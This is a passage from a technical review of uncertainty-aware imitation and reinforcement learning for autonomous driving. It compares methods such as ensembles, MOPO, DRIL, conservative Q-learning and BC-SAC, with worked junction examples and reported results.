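The fall from 122 to 69 is some of the best evidence that a value function can use epistemic uncertainty to prevent failures. Both counts are from training, when much is still unfamiliar to the policy. Stachowicz and Levine did not measure how much time the car spent in uncertain states, and the car could not choose between familiar and unfamiliar routes. Their method also assumes that some cautious action, such as driving slowly, is safe.

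### Slowing down and steering away

Some earlier experiments added uncertainty to a prediction of collisions. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained an ensemble with dropout to predict from a camera image whether a planned movement would end in a collision. If m is the average output and d its standard deviation, the cautious estimate of the probability is:

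P = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + βd))

The weight β sets how cautious the robot is. The planner multiplies the collision probability P by the square of the robot's speed, which penalizes fast collisions more than slow ones, and adds a penalty for deviating from the target speed. When m is −3, the collision probability is 4.7% without the uncertainty term. It rises to 27% with the term if d is 2 and β is 1. The robot would then have to reduce its speed by more than half to keep the same expected collision cost.

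Any penalty on speed would slow a simulated quadrotor down, so Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimate itself made it safer by replacing βd with a constant. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one improved it only by making the quadrotor fly much too slowly. With the real estimate, the quadrotor collided at lower speeds during training and could still learn to fly near its target speed.

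On a small real car, accounting for uncertainty reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, in two training runs per setting. The finished policy completed almost 70% of its drives without a collision, whether or not it accounted for uncertainty. The planner looked two seconds ahead and had no value function to estimate costs beyond that. The car learnt to enter unfamiliar places slowly, which makes a crash less harmful but does not keep the car out of those places.

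Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, wanted the vehicle to steer away instead, since slowing down can be dangerous on a motorway. Their simulated vehicle chooses among 11 directions. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout on, predict the probability of a collision in each direction. The planner takes the direction with the lowest cost:

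cost = λᵥ × variance + 25 × mean collision probability + 2 × time to goal

The weight λᵥ reaches 200 by the end of training. Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with one moving obstacle, then tested it under conditions it had never met. They added noise to its observations, hid the obstacle's position or speed, or dropped a fifth of the observations. The variance was two to seven times as high as in training. The vehicle gave the obstacle more room and collided less often than a version with λᵥ set to zero, except that the two collided about equally often when observations were dropped.

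This comes close to active avoidance, because the vehicle chose a direction in which its predictions were more certain. But it had already detected the unfamiliar obstacle, and its planner compared only short movements. The uncertainty estimate also barely rose when Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with obstacles that made way for it and tested it with ones that did not, a change that matters on real roads.

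### Rejecting uncertain actions and asking for advice

An ensemble of value networks can also rule out individual actions. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks to drive a truck on a simulated three-lane motorway. They added a second network with fixed random weights to each one, which makes the ten estimates differ where there is little data. The policy rejects an action if the standard deviation of the estimates exceeds 2% of their mean. If it rejects every action, the truck brakes hard.

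In one test, a car stood still in the truck's lane, which had never happened in training. An ordinary DQN braked too late. The ensemble also ranked holding speed as the best action, but its uncertainty exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped car came within the 200-metre sensor range. At 25 metres per second, the truck needed about 78 metres to stop, so it still had room to do so.

In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the lane the truck would have used to overtake. The estimates for changing lane were too uncertain, so the truck braked gently, let the car pass and then overtook. Over those few seconds, the truck actively avoided an unfamiliar encounter by choosing a more familiar action. However, this was a single demonstration, and the fast car was already in view.

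Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, used the same kind of rule at junctions, with giving way as the fallback. The rule removed all the collisions in 100 test drives that resembled the training, and most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, faster than any in training. In the 2021 truck study, a similar threshold reduced collisions with unusually fast traffic almost to zero, but more of the drives ran out of time, so some of the added safety came from not crossing.

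In these studies, the thresholds took effect only after training, whereas Abouelazm and colleagues used uncertainty during training to decide when an expert should drive. Their policy controlled a car's speed at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. When either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values, a rule-based expert took over for five steps. The policy then had to drive for at least five steps before the expert could take over again. The expert's actions went into the same training data as the policy's and earned rewards by the same rules.

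At junctions that the policy had not trained on, the success rate rose from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. When the expert was available for 75% of training instead of 50%, the success rates fell to 64% and 47%, below the rates without advice. Advice that lasted only one step also did not help.

The trained policy drives without the expert, so the advice can make it better at handling difficult junctions. But its reward contains no penalty for uncertainty, and a separate controller steers the car along a fixed route, so the policy had no incentive to choose a more familiar road and no way to do so. Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a rule that stops the car when aleatoric uncertainty is unusually high, which raised the success rate in the fairly dense traffic from 74% to 76%.

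### Moving forward to see more

At a blind junction, a self-driving car may have to briefly enter a more uncertain position to become more certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden car is coming, and the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second taken. Crossing immediately takes 5 seconds, so the average penalty is 105 points. Creeping forward first adds 5 seconds but reveals whether a car is coming. If one is, the self-driving car waits another 5 seconds before crossing. The average penalty is then 10.5 points.

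The benefit comes from deciding after looking. For possible observations o and actions a:

E[maxₐ q(o, a)] ≥ maxₐ E[q(o, a)]

On the left, the car chooses the best action for each observation, while on the right it has to choose one action for all of them. A value function trained in closed loop can learn this benefit, because the simulator generates a new view after the car moves. A cloned policy creeps forward only if the recorded drivers did so in similar views.

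*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) explored whether a policy could learn such behaviour at junctions without traffic signals. The learned policies beat a common rule-based method on several measures, including success rate and completion time, but were limited in handling new situations. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a reward that combines progress with a measure of risk. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (2024) argues that a car has to move and look for itself when other vehicles block its view or visibility is very poor.

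A planner can also calculate the benefit without reinforcement learning. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes a planner that accounts for what the car will be able to see later. At a blind T-junction, it edges the car forward and accelerates once the road is clear. A comparison planner assumes the car will learn nothing new on the way. In its calculations, the area a hidden vehicle might reach keeps growing, so the car never leaves the junction.

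An uncertainty cost can have the same effect if it covers only the present moment. A car that stops whenever its uncertainty rises would stay at the line, because the first metre forward may expose it to traffic it cannot yet see. A value function adds up the cost over the whole drive, so the car can accept two uncertain seconds to prevent ten more.

### Seeking uncertainty in training

Avoidance can also prevent a policy from learning. Suppose the ensemble keeps training on what the policy encounters in the simulator. Once the policy switches to route B, the ensemble gets no new data from the tram track, and the uncertainty there stays at 4. Another 50 crossings might have reduced it to 0.5. With a λ of 4, the total penalty would then be 32 points for A and 42 for B, but the policy never makes those crossings and stays on the slower route permanently. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot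 that overestimates its uncertainty will be "perpetually scared".

Training methods therefore often encourage a policy to try uncertain actions. In the studies by Hoel and colleagues, one randomly chosen network controls each training drive. If that network overrates an unfamiliar action, the policy tries it and the resulting data corrects the estimate. Lütjens and colleagues start λᵥ at −50,000, so that high variance lowers an action's cost and makes the vehicle more likely to choose it, then raise λᵥ steadily to 200. In a test with an obstacle close ahead, a fixed positive weight produced a policy that collided in 80% of runs, while the changing weight produced a better policy.

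Marvi and colleagues use other cars to create the uncertain situations. In their method, UncArms, copies of one policy drive together in a simulator. Half of them earn an extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, and the other half receive only the ordinary driving reward. The extra reward is the average change in uncertainty among the three nearest cars, so a car gains nothing by staying close to one that is already uncertain. Training begins with 750 million steps of normal driving, because introducing the extra reward at the start gave worse results.

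In tests, every car drives in the ordinary role. The table shows the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision.

| Dataset | Ordinary self-play | UncArms |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, used in training | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| nuPlan, new to the policy | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| Argoverse 2, new to the policy | 78.03% | 82.39% |

The gains were larger on the two datasets the policy had not trained on, which suggests that training on difficult encounters helped it handle new ones. However, on the Waymo maps, the overall collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25%, and cars left the road slightly more often. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts to reach the goal. The reward did not cover traffic rules such as right of way.

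UncArms aims to leave the policy with fewer situations it would need to avoid, rather than teaching the car to avoid uncertainty. The ordinary role is not penalized for uncertainty, and the finished policy does not calculate its uncertainty while driving.

Seeking uncertainty in a simulator can still help the car avoid it on the road, where a crash has real consequences. If the simulated tram track behaves like the real one, practice justifiably lowers the car's uncertainty, and it can use the faster route. The uncertainty cost then applies mainly to places that practice could not make familiar. If the simulated track has the wrong grip or appearance, practice lowers the uncertainty just as much, and the car takes route A with unjustified confidence. Engineers would need to check the uncertainty estimate against real driving before relying on it.

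Practice also helps little if the uncertainty estimate partly measures chance. Cars rewarded for confusing neighbouring cars could keep creating encounters that nobody can predict, and no amount of training would make those encounters familiar.

Switching from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it also requires more training if the policy relies on a value function. Lütjens and colleagues can change λᵥ at any time because their planner recalculates the cost for every movement. But a value function trained with a negative λ rates the tram track as worth visiting, and that estimate has already spread back to the junction. Engineers would have to retrain it with a positive λ, using the ensemble's uncertainty after practice, so that the new cost spreads back to the decision at the junction.

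## Learning from recorded driving with a penalty for leaving the data

Practising on the tram track requires a simulator that contains one. Engineers who have only recordings can instead train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The policy then practises on the model's predictions. This is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data. But the world model has the same gaps as the recordings. If the policy tries something no driver did, the model still predicts a next state, and there is no new data to correct a wrong prediction. A penalty for uncertainty can discourage the policy from relying on such predictions.

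### A policy from 45 minutes of motorway video

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a policy entirely from traffic-camera recordings. Cameras on a 30-storey building beside Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area filmed six lanes and a slip road for 45 minutes. The recordings contain 5,596 car trajectories, or about 2 million steps, and the researchers used 80% of the trajectories for training. Each state consists of the car's position, its velocity and a small overhead image of the car, its neighbours and the lane markings. An action is a change in speed and direction.

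Their world model, which they call a forward model, has the form:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(s₁, …, sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. The random input zₜ stands for whatever the past and the action do not determine, such as whether the next driver changes lane. To train the policy, the software starts from a recorded sequence of states. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy chooses an action for that predicted state, and so on for T steps. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the policy to minimise:

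Σᵢ [C(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) + λ U(ŝₜ₊ᵢ)], for i from 1 to T

The task cost C rises when the car gets close to other cars or overlaps a lane marking. U is the uncertainty cost, with a weight λ of 0.5. To calculate it, the software feeds the same input through the model K times with dropout on and adds up the variances of all the numbers in the predicted state:

U(ŝₜ₊₁) = Σⱼ Varₖ[fₖ(s₁, …, sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)ⱼ]

All K passes use the same zₜ, so U leaves out the chance events that z represents and mainly measures epistemic uncertainty. Otherwise, the penalty would also apply to the ordinary unpredictability of traffic on a busy motorway. Henaff and colleagues also subtract the average uncertainty on the training data and set negative results to zero, so a normal level of uncertainty adds no penalty.

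Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so training can work out how a small change in the first action would alter the uncertainty several steps later. Let U₃ be the uncertainty of the third prediction, which the model makes from ŝ₂. If the model used only the latest state and the later actions stayed the same, the effect of the first action a₀ would be:

∂U₃/∂a₀ = (∂U₃/∂ŝ₂) (∂ŝ₂/∂ŝ₁) (∂ŝ₁/∂a₀)

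Suppose that an initial turn makes the car drift 0.1 metres further sideways at each step, and that uncertainty equals the square of the distance from the drivers' usual line. The uncertainty is 0.01 after one step and 1 after ten. Its slope with respect to the initial turn is 0.2 after one step and 20 after ten, so the penalty at the tenth step corrects the turn a hundred times as strongly as the penalty at the first. A loss that covered only the next state would barely correct the turn.

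These gradients carry later costs back to earlier actions within T steps, as the Bellman equation does through value estimates. Henaff and colleagues used no value function, so costs beyond the last predicted step have no effect on training. To learn to choose the side road before the roadworks, their policy would have to train on predictions at least 14 seconds long.

### Results with and without the uncertainty cost

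Henaff and colleagues tested the policies on trajectories kept out of training. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without colliding or leaving the road. The other cars replayed their recorded paths without reacting, so some collisions might not have happened in real traffic. The last three policies in the table trained on several steps predicted by a model without the random input.

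| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.3% |
| Task cost only | 0.0% |
| Matching the recorded path | 63.7% |
| Task cost and uncertainty cost | 69.1% |

The best version, which included the random input, reached 74.8%.

Without the uncertainty cost, the policy did worse than a car that never braked or steered. In a direct comparison, it travelled only 15 metres on average, against 169 for the policy trained with the cost. The model predicted a lower task cost for it (0.05 against 0.13), but with much higher uncertainty (1,081.2 against 0.4). The policy had found actions for which the model wrongly predicted safe driving. In a simulator, it would have tried those actions and crashed, and the crashes would have corrected the model.

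This experiment comes closer to testing avoidance than most of the earlier ones, because it compares the same training method with and without the uncertainty penalty and reports the resulting uncertainty. But the figures of 1,081.2 and 0.4 come from the model's predictions, not from the test drives, and they use the same measure that the policy was trained to reduce. The penalty stopped the policy from driving in ways that no human had, but every car drove along the same stretch of motorway, so the experiment did not test whether the policy would choose a familiar road over an unfamiliar one.

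Training also depends on a world model that responds to the policy's actions. A model can predict recordings well even when it treats the effects of braking or steering as chance, which is represented by the variable z. When Henaff and colleagues trained a policy with values of z inferred from the recordings instead of randomly sampled ones, its success rate fell from 63.6% to 19.2%. They suspect that z had absorbed some of the effects of the recorded actions.

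### Disagreement among cloned policies as a reward

The uncertainty cost can also come from policies instead of a world model. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, a method known as DRIL, train an ensemble of cloned policies, each on its own random resample of the demonstrations. They then train a further policy on the sum of two costs. One is the cloning loss, measured in the expert's states. The other is the ensemble's variance for the action that the policy takes:

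J(π) = J_BC(π) + E[Varₖ πₖ(a | s)]

The average E covers the states that π reaches by its own actions, so an earlier action can lower the second cost. This was impossible when the uncertainty came from fixed recordings. DRIL needs no new expert labels, but the policy has to drive in a simulator or another training environment.

In practice, Brantley and colleagues replace the variance with a reward of +1 when it is below a threshold and −1 when it is above. The threshold is a high percentile of the variance on the demonstrations. At the tram track junction, suppose the variance exceeds the threshold only during the ten seconds on the track. With 20 decisions a second and no discounting, route A earns 400 points on ordinary road and loses 200 on the track, for a total of 200, while route B earns 800, so the reward favours the familiar route.

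However, waiting at the junction for 60 seconds would earn 1,200 points. The cloning loss discourages waiting, because the recorded drivers did not do it, but it also pulls the policy towards route A, which nine of the ten drivers chose. Whether the policy takes route B depends on the balance between the two terms.

Brantley and colleagues give another reason to keep the cloning loss. Suppose a demonstrator takes a wrong turn one time in ten. Both turns appear in the data, so the cloned policies differ little in how often they take each one, and a policy that always takes the wrong turn receives almost no uncertainty penalty.

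DRIL matched or beat cloning on most of six Atari games and did about as well as cloning on most of six simulated control tasks. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tested it on CarRacing, a game in which the policy drives round a new track each time using images from above, with demonstrations recorded from two expert programs. With one demonstration, the best DRIL policy scored 61% higher than the best cloned policy for the first expert and 112% higher for the second. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 6% higher for the first and 7% lower for the second.

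That pattern suggests the disagreement reward helps most when coverage is poor. But each configuration had only one training run, and Petrazzini and Antonelo used in-game scores to choose the best DRIL policies. An engineer with only recordings would not have those scores.

### Adding a plan to a cloned policy

*SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) used predicted uncertainty without reinforcement learning. Its robots have a cloned policy, a world model and a third network that learns to remove added noise from familiar states. When this network reconstructs a state badly, the state is probably unlike the demonstrations.

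At each step, the robot searches for a sequence of actions that would lead to a familiar state at the end of the plan. It then adds a fraction of the first planned action to the policy's output:

aₜ = π(sₜ) + 0.2 × aₚ

Here aₚ is the first action of the plan. The robot also stops if the uncertainty it predicts along its path exceeds a threshold.

The gains were small. In simulation, a robot arm's average successes out of 50 rose from 7.6 to 8.8 when moving a cube, and from 3.4 to 5.9 when stacking two. The averages cover ten trained versions, and the results varied by more than the gains. The stopping rule was more useful. When it included up to ten predicted states, it detected failures in fewer steps with about the same accuracy.

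Combining two actions could be unsafe in a car. If the policy steers 15 degrees left around an object and the plan steers 15 degrees right, the combined action is 12 degrees left, which may not clear the object. A safer design would choose between complete paths, as worst-case planning does.

### Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning usually trains a value function as well as a policy. The value function can overestimate the return of actions that are not in the recordings, because the data has no outcomes to correct the estimate. Pessimistic methods lower the estimated return where data is sparse.

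Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this with a world model and a penalised reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the error in the model's prediction of the next state. The penalty has a precise justification. Let V(s) be the policy's true value from state s. The policy's return in the model differs from its real return only because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next state, and each such error matters by the difference in V between the predicted and real states. If u is at least as large as the true error everywhere, subtracting the largest difference it could make gives:

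real return ≥ return in the model with r̃ as the reward

Training the policy to maximise the right-hand side therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return. If the reward is at most 1 per step, λ is γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. A prediction error of one percentage point then carries a penalty of about one step's maximum reward, because the error can affect every later step.

The guarantee fails if u is too small anywhere the policy goes. Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that u is reliable, but in practice they estimate it from the variance their learned models predict. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that ensemble variance mixes the effects of missing data with real randomness, and that researchers have interpreted penalties based on it as measuring either one or both.

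MOPO predicts short sequences from recorded states and uses the value function to connect them, so it need not predict a whole journey. If the recordings include drivers on the tram track, sequences that start there can incur the penalty, and value updates can propagate it back to the junction.

MOReL, published by Kidambi and colleagues the same year, sets a hard limit instead. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it ends a predicted sequence when the policy leaves the area the data covers. In the junction example with a λ of 4, MOPO's soft penalty gives route A a total of 46 points, where lower is better. If traffic lengthened route B from 40 to 45 seconds, B's total would be 47 and the policy would return to A. If the tram track exceeded MOReL's limit, MOReL would reject A however slow B became.

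Ending a sequence early must also carry a large penalty, which MOReL supplies. Without it, if the policy loses one point per second and the sequence stops when the car reaches the track, route A appears to lose only 10 points, so the policy would prefer it. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) combines both ideas for connected cars at a motorway slip road, by penalising uncertain predictions and cutting off sequences that become too uncertain.

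Conservative Q-learning needs no world model. Along with the usual Bellman error, training minimises a term that lowers the values of all actions and raises the value of the recorded one:

w × [log Σₐ exp q(s, a) − q(s, a_recorded)]

The weight w sets how cautious the method is. The penalty discourages actions that are rare in the data, but it does not measure whether they lead to unfamiliar states. At the tram track junction, suppose routes A and B have the same value. The first part of the penalty lowers both values by 0.5w, while the second raises A by 0.9w and B by 0.1w on average, so overall A rises and B falls. Conservative Q-learning would therefore favour the drivers' usual route, even though the policy has less relevant data there.

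### What the driving tests measured

In *UMBRELLA* (2021), Diehl and colleagues trained a world model that predicts several ways traffic might develop, and used it to plan while driving. They report the method worked well in demanding simulations and on a public dataset of real driving.

Good driving results alone would not show that a planner avoids unfamiliar states. A more pessimistic planner might, for instance, change lanes less often and so enter fewer unfamiliar states, but it might also collide less simply because it attempted fewer manoeuvres.

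Other driving methods use uncertainty for a different purpose. In *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a decision transformer on 5,400 simulated drives in which a search program steered a car through a roundabout. This type of network predicts the next recorded action from earlier states and actions and from the return that followed. At test time, engineers set the return to a high value.

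Zhang and colleagues first trained one such network as a teacher. They then trained an identical student with a weighted loss:

L = −(1/M) Σₜ wₜ log π(aₜ)

M is the number of recorded moments, and wₜ increases with the entropy of the teacher's prediction, so training puts more weight on moments when the teacher was unsure. The weight does not discourage actions that lead to such moments. If the teacher was unsure on the tram track, training would put more weight on copying what the drivers did there.

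The difference in weight was also modest, with the most uncertain moments counting about 1.3 times as much as the least uncertain. The student collided in 1.25% of runs, compared with 6% for an ordinary decision transformer. This shows that the student drove more safely, but not that it avoided uncertain situations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy chooses safer manoeuvres when it is unsure, yet their method does not give the finished policy any measure of its uncertainty.

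In the same tests, conservative Q-learning collided in 49% of runs and reached the exit in only 14%. One comparison in one simulator does not establish how well the method drives, but it shows that a pessimistic objective can still produce an unsafe policy. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) applied conservative Q-learning to Waymo's recordings and used ensemble uncertainty to choose training examples. Like the decision transformer's weights, this emphasizes difficult moments but does not train the policy to avoid them.

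### Why looking ahead matters more than the method's name

These methods do not divide neatly into imitation that ignores uncertainty and reinforcement learning that avoids it.

| Method | Usual label | Later states affect the action | Uncertainty is a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation | No | No |
| Matching the recorded path | Imitation | Yes | No |
| DRIL | Imitation | Yes | Yes |
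| SAFARI | Imitation | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty-weighted decision transformer | Offline reinforcement learning | Only through the recorded return | No |
| Conservative Q-learning | Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | No, it penalises rare actions |
| MOPO | Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |

The best evidence that looking ahead matters comes from Henaff and colleagues' two imitation policies, which learned from the same recordings without an uncertainty cost. The cloned policy learned to match one action at a time and succeeded in 7.3% of runs. The other policy learned to match the recorded path over several predicted steps, so its training included the later effects of each action, and it succeeded in 63.7%. With the forward model with the random input, however, path matching succeeded in only 4.6% of runs.

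Predicting several steps ahead was not enough either, since the policy trained that way with only a task cost never succeeded. For a car to avoid uncertainty, its training or planning has to predict where an action will lead and penalize uncertainty there. SAFARI does both with a cloned policy and a planner, but the uncertainty-weighted decision transformer does not do both, although it is labeled offline reinforcement learning.

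### When the uncertainty estimate is wrongly low

A policy trained to minimise an uncertainty estimate can do so by finding familiar states, or by finding unfamiliar states that the estimate wrongly rates as familiar. The better the policy searches, the more likely it is to find these errors. Suppose that 1,000 manoeuvres would lead to unfamiliar states, and the estimate wrongly rates 1% of those states as familiar. A manoeuvre picked at random has a 1% chance of avoiding the penalty, but a policy that compares all 1,000 will find about ten that avoid it, and will choose one of them if its task reward is high. DriveTTO's planners had the same problem when extra candidate paths gave a single scorer more chances to overrate one.

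In Petrazzini and Antonelo's experiment, the policy that scored 802 at its best had fallen to 218 by the end of about 3 million training steps. In some of the other configurations, the ensemble's disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track. Those policies received a reward of +1 at nearly every step, which gave little information about which actions were better, and further training moved them away from the cloned policies they had started from. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent the decline.

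Their formula for uncertainty also has a loophole. It multiplies the ensemble's variance by the size of the action:

u(s, a) = aᵀ Σ(s) a

Σ(s) is the covariance of the ensemble's predicted actions, and a contains the steering and the throttle or brake. If the steering variance is 0.25 and the car only steers, full steering has an uncertainty of 0.25 and a tenth of full steering has 0.0025. Coasting straight ahead has an uncertainty of zero, however much the cloned policies disagree. Petrazzini and Antonelo noted that the score depends on the size of the action but did not test whether this contributed to the decline. Engineers could remove this dependence by adding up the variances without multiplying by the action.

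Blind spots also weaken the theoretical guarantee. Brantley and colleagues prove that DRIL's extra cost compared with the expert is at most 3kκTε, where k, T and ε have the same meanings as in the bounds on cloning. The factor κ compares how well the data covers familiar states with the ensemble's smallest variance outside them. In a three-state example, the variance outside the data is about 1/12 and κ is at most 12. If the ensemble happened to agree in one unfamiliar state and the smallest variance fell to 1/1,200, the limit on κ would rise to 1,200.

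Recordings can also mislead every network in the same way. In the earlier example of the parked van, the expert slowed down only when a hidden pedestrian was about to step out. A world model trained on the learner's camera images would learn that pedestrians appear after the car slows down and never when it keeps its speed. A policy trained in that model could then learn to drive fast past vans so that no pedestrian appears. The world models in an ensemble would agree on this error, because the recordings support it.

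Engineers can reduce these failures by using short predicted sequences that begin in recorded states, which give errors less time to build up. Adding a cloning loss keeps the policy near the demonstrations. Engineers can also compare the ensemble with a second one that is not used to train the policy, and stop training when the two begin to differ, which can be a sign that the first has become too optimistic. The second ensemble should use a different network design or different inputs, because copies of the first may miss the same errors. Petrazzini and Antonelo suggest showing the ensemble examples of states that should count as unfamiliar, and using held-out demonstrations to decide which version of the policy to keep.

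*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues) does not use an uncertainty estimate, because estimates from deep networks can be unreliable. Instead, it lowers the value of states and actions that come from the world model and do not resemble the data. Avoiding the uncertainty estimate removes one source of error, but the method may also penalise accurate predictions.

The most direct remedy is to collect new data from the places where the policy now drives. This data corrects both the world model and the uncertainty estimate, but collecting it means the training is no longer offline.

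### Good actions that nobody recorded

The best action may be missing from the recordings. The nine drivers at the tram track found the crossing easy and took it at normal speed. A car with little data about the track might do better to cross at walking pace, but no recording shows this. A strong penalty for leaving the data would make the slow crossing score lower than the fast one, and so discourage the caution the car needs.

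Yu and colleagues designed MOPO partly to address this problem. They argue that a policy sometimes has to leave the data, because the recorded drivers may have driven badly or been doing a different task. Their penalty depends on the model's estimated error instead of how rare the action is. If the model has learned from other streets how a car moves at walking pace, it may predict the slow crossing accurately, and the penalty would then be small. Conservative Q-learning would lower the crossing's value because no driver chose it.

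Tuning the weight λ cannot remove this trade-off, because the same value applies to both useful new actions and dangerous ones. Engineers can sometimes improve the estimate instead. Braking follows the same physics on the tram track as on ordinary roads, so a world model that includes this physics does not need a recording of every speed. But the model cannot use physics to predict whether a cyclist will swerve to avoid the rails, so the penalty for that uncertainty should remain until someone has recorded what cyclists do there.

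## Training with both imitation and reinforcement learning

Most recent driving systems combine imitation learning, which trains a policy on recorded human driving, with reinforcement learning, which lets the policy try other actions in a simulator and learn from the results. Imitation gives the policy a safe start and teaches it habits that other road users expect, so engineers don't have to write each habit into a reward. Reinforcement learning adds a training signal where demonstrations are scarce, because a simulated collision lowers the reward even in a situation no recorded driver encountered.

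Used alone, a cloning loss does not penalize collisions, and a simple reward can leave out things that every driver takes for granted. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### Waymo's BC-SAC

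Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behaviour cloning (BC) with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a value function and a policy together and gives the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. Leaving out that bonus, their method, BC-SAC, maximises:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + β E_D[log π(a | s)]

The first average is over the states the policy reaches in the simulator, and the second is over the recorded data D. The weight β sets how much imitation counts. The policy learns from both terms in states similar to the recorded ones, and mainly from the reward elsewhere. In practice, training alternates between the two terms, with eight reinforcement learning updates for every cloning update.

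The reward penalises closeness to other road users and to the edge of the road:

r = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest road user, and e is the distance past the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car half a metre from a van and half a metre inside the road edge loses 0.5 for each, while a car at least a metre from both loses nothing. The penalty therefore starts before the car crashes. The reward has no term for uncertainty or traffic rules.

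The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, of which 6.4 million were used for training. In the simulator, the other road users replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether Waymo's existing planner would have a collision or near miss if it drove a segment again. They used its scores to group the test segments by difficulty.

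The table gives the percentage of segments in which each policy collided or left the road. Every policy was trained on the hardest tenth of the training segments. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in the simulator to drive like a human.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
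| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

In the hardest group, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than cloning. On the full test set, which comes from a different period, it did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made up much of the shortfall with little loss of safety.

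BC-SAC also performed well with less data. After training on 40,000 difficult segments, it failed in 3.61% of the hardest test segments, while cloning failed in 5.79% of them after training on 400,000.

The replayed traffic complicates the comparison because it doesn't react to the car being tested. In 15 of 40 sampled BC-SAC failures, another car hit the BC-SAC car after it had left the recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Real drivers might have braked. But BC-SAC also had 7 collisions from bad merges or entering the wrong lane, while closed-loop imitation had none.

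These results show robustness in difficult traffic, but at most indirect avoidance of uncertainty, because the policy could learn to avoid only places where it had crashed or nearly crashed. Lu and colleagues used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity because they found it hard to measure directly how unfamiliar a whole scene is. The training also gave little weight to later penalties. Its discount factor was 0.92 per step, so if the policy made 15 decisions a second, the rate of the recordings, a penalty three seconds away kept only about 2% of its weight. The turning before the roadworks is 14 seconds from the first cones, so at that rate a penalty at the cones would have almost no effect on the decision to turn.

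### What the combination does at the junction

At the tram track junction, nine of the ten recorded drivers took route A. If the policy takes A with probability p, and q_A and q_B are the expected returns of the two routes, the combined objective is:

p q_A + (1 − p) q_B + β[0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p)]

It is largest where:

q_A − q_B + β[0.9/p − 0.1/(1 − p)] = 0

When the reward counts only time, the return is −30 for route A and −40 for route B. Adding an uncertainty penalty with λ = 4, as in the earlier example, changes the returns to −46 for A and −42 for B. The table shows how often the best policy takes route A.

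| Reward | β = 0.8 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 99% | 97% |
| Time and uncertainty | 18% | 68% |

Without an uncertainty cost, reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely than the drivers to cross the tram track, because A is faster. With the cost, the policy can learn to prefer B, but the cloning term pulls it back towards A. Lowering β weakens that pull but makes the driving less human-like everywhere else.

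### Rewards that keep the car near the recorded path

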